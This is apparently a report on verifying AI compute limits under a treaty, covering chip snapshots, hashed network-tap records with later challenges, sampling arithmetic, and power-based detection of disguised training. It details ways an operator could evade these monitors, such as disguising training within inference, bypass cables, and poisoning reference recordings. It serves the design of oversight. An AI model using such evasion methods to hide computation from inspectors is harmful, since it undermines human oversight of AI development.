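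The draft by Scher and colleagues would limit training runs to 10^24 operations. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would need to examine about 630 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit. If the limit were about 10^26, five or six chips a month would be enough. The company could send the chips to a neutral site, so inspectors might not have to enter the data center.

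The firmware is the weak point. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its protections, and hoped that inspectors would find the resulting physical damage. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that there is still no monitoring firmware that can prove to an outsider that it is unaltered. Much of the recent work instead uses equipment outside the chips.

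### Network taps and later challenges

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes a system that governments could add to existing data centers. It assumes that two rival states will never trust each other's chips. Chips would work in pods of perhaps a few hundred, and each pod could communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. The system would work as follows:

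1. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and computes a hash for every batch of data. The tap has fixed circuits and no software, which gives hackers less to attack.
2. The tap signs the hashes digitally and sends them to the inspectorate. A glass splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can check that no secrets are leaving with them.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or enough information to reproduce it exactly. It also keeps a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as the answer to a user's question.
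4. At any later time, the inspectorate picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the records behind them.
5. The operator feeds those records into a sealed computing room inside the data center. At least three sets of computers, supplied by the operator, the inspectorate and a third party, check the records against the hashes and re-run the work.
6. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict. The records never leave the building.

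The hash and the re-run detect different kinds of deception. Suppose a company answers a question in March with a prohibited model, and the inspectorate challenges that record in June. If the company claims it used a permitted model, re-running the question on that model will give a different answer from the one in the record. If the company edits the record to match the permitted model's answer, the record will no longer match the hash from March.

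The re-run has to be exact, which is difficult because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. The operator would have to record those details too. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding for a model with 4 billion parameters, using software he describes as a proof of concept.

### Why a missing record counts against the operator

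Under Cankaya's design, the inspectorate holds a hash for every record, and an operator that cannot produce the matching record fails the challenge. Without such hashes, a missing log normally proves little. The operator could not avoid detection by destroying an encryption key, because every later challenge would fail, or by shutting down the tap, because the inspectorate would stop receiving hashes.

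The operator could still prefer failing a challenge to exposing a violation, since the inspectors would know that something was missing but not what. The penalty for failing would therefore have to be about as severe as the penalty for a prohibited run. Such a penalty would be harsh on an operator whose disk had failed. Cankaya wants both sides to measure how often honest faults occur and to agree beforehand on an investigation that can distinguish them from cheating.

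Keeping the records may also be expensive. If a site with 100,000 chips sent out 16 gigabits of text answers a second, it would produce about 173 terabytes a day. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing 90 days of data would cost about $310,000 a month. But a real site also moves files and other data, and Cankaya lists the mix of traffic as an open question. If the total were 100 times larger, storage would cost $31 million a month, or about a fifth of the cost of owning and running the chips at $2 an hour each. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system only if it adds less than 10% to the cost of the hardware.

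### How many records to check

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

| Records checked | Chance if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
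| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data center. The formula has the same form as the one for random visits to a centrifuge plant, but inspectors at the plant can detect a violation only if it is under way when they arrive. At a data center, they can sample records of a violation that ended weeks ago.

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which records the inspectors will choose, that checking a false record always exposes it, and that all work leaves a record. If checks exposed only half of the false records examined, 300 checks would give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%.

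The chance of catching a violation also depends on what counts as one record. If an operator disguised a prohibited training run as one job among a million, 300 random checks would have a 0.03% chance of picking it. Inspectors could instead choose jobs in proportion to the chip time they used. If the run took 1% of the site's chip time, each check would have a 1% chance of picking it, and 300 checks would again have about a 95% chance of picking it at least once. Cankaya suggests making each record cover a very small piece of work, so that a large job produces many records.

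By the same arithmetic, inspectors could probably detect even very fast runs. Suppose a cluster of 98,000 chips reaches 10^24 operations in 6.3 hours and continues for another 6.3. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days, as Shavit proposes, about 2,600 of the chips, or 2.6%, would save an incriminating one during the second 6.3 hours. Inspectors who examined 100 randomly chosen chips, even weeks later, would have a 93% chance of finding at least one of those snapshots.

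### Guards and unfinished parts

An operator could bypass the network taps by running a second cable into the pod. Cankaya's design therefore requires continuous monitoring of the people who enter the data center, the devices they touch, the taps' cabling and the outside of the building. Sensors would monitor for radio and sound signals that might carry data past the taps. Cankaya thinks defences could keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second. At 1 kilobit a second, sending 4 terabytes of weights would take about 1,000 years. An employee could carry them out on a disk in minutes, so the guards matter more than the radio sensors.

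The design is better suited to inference than to training, which is a serious drawback for a treaty that limits training. Chips in different pods exchange enormous amounts of data during a large training run, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one pod or tap much faster cables. Small pods would still slow a violator down, since 300 chips working alone would need about 96 days to reach 10^24 operations.

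Cankaya published the draft to invite experts to find its mistakes, and says its analysis of possible attacks is under-developed. Some parts of the proposed system already exist. Stock exchanges use network taps to record their traffic, and researchers have built a switch that removes hidden messages from the timing and labelling of data packets. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version of that switch with fixed circuits, which nobody has built yet.

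Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about it, might eventually replace the sealed room. One system took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had correctly processed about 2,000 tokens. At that speed, 300 checks a day would occupy three chips, but much larger models would need more. These proofs also do not yet reproduce a chip's exact rounding.

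### Recognising training from its power use

Several experiments in 2026 tested Scher and Thiergart's doubt that power use would reveal disguised work.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. They then tested it on four disguises, leaving each one out of the training data when testing it, and the software caught three of them at least 99% of the time.

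The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small weight updates into a stream of inference, and the software detected it 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. An operator cannot fake the probe's readings in software, but inspectors would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. The experiment doesn't show whether the method works on other kinds of chip.

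Chips also measure their own power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such measurements once a second on nine models of chip and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. For the hardest disguises, they let an evader trying to hide training study an earlier version of the detector. An improved version caught these disguises 43 to 87% of the time when it had not seen that disguise before.

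This method needs no new sensors, but an operator that controls the chips could send inspectors false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware prevents both. For now, the method is better suited to a cloud provider checking its customers than to inspectors checking a government, because the customers do not control the underlying machines.

Inspectors could also check whether a chip is doing its declared work, without trying to identify any other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 during permitted work and looked for departures from that pattern. This method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm shows only that the chip ran undeclared work, which could be a harmless scientific calculation.

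The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but if the rate held, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

The reference recordings are another weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recordings, the monitor may learn to accept training as permitted work, with no sign that it has failed. In one test, adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work was enough to hide the training that most resembled inference.

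A meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the power rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The software detected undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute recordings. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of the recordings, but the software still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

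That study used only synthetic power recordings, so it does not show how well the method would work at a real data center. The meter detects a rhythm but not its cause, and inference in regular batches might look similar. Batteries that smooth a site's power could remove the rhythm, though inspectors could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

Power use is also a poor guide to how much computing took place, because the energy an operation needs depends on the data and the number format. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured A100 chips and found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. The tightest extra checks, which included re-running the declared work, reduced the maximum hidden work to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would equal the work of 5,900 chips, which could reach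 10^24 operations in about five days.

### What short-notice visits would still be for

Inspectors would still have to check for tampering. Within a minute of hearing that inspectors were coming, an operator could unplug a cable that bypassed a tap, so catching it would require guards on site or an unannounced visit. Physical attacks on a chip usually leave damage that is very hard to hide, according to Shavit, so inspectors could look for it days later. Cankaya suggests making the splitters and other optical parts easy to swap, so that either side could take one to a laboratory with almost no notice.

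Visits could also show whether declared chips were still where they should be. If a company had moved 1,000 of its 100,000 chips to a secret site, inspectors who asked to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that was missing. The notice period would have to be shorter than the time needed to bring a chip back.

An alarm could also trigger a visit, as with the monitors that Goldston and colleagues proposed for centrifuge plants. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate without assuming a violation. Inspectors could first challenge the records from the minutes around the alarm, and travel to the site only if those records did not explain the alarm.

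These methods don't work at an undeclared site. A secret data center would have no taps, probes or meters, so it would produce no hashes to challenge and no alarms, and inspectors could check every record at every declared site without learning of it. Shavit proposed tracking every new chip from the factory to prevent secret stockpiles, but hundreds of thousands were already in use by 2023, and governments might not be able to find them all. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. A state that gathered 1% of them in one building could reach 10^24 operations in about three days.
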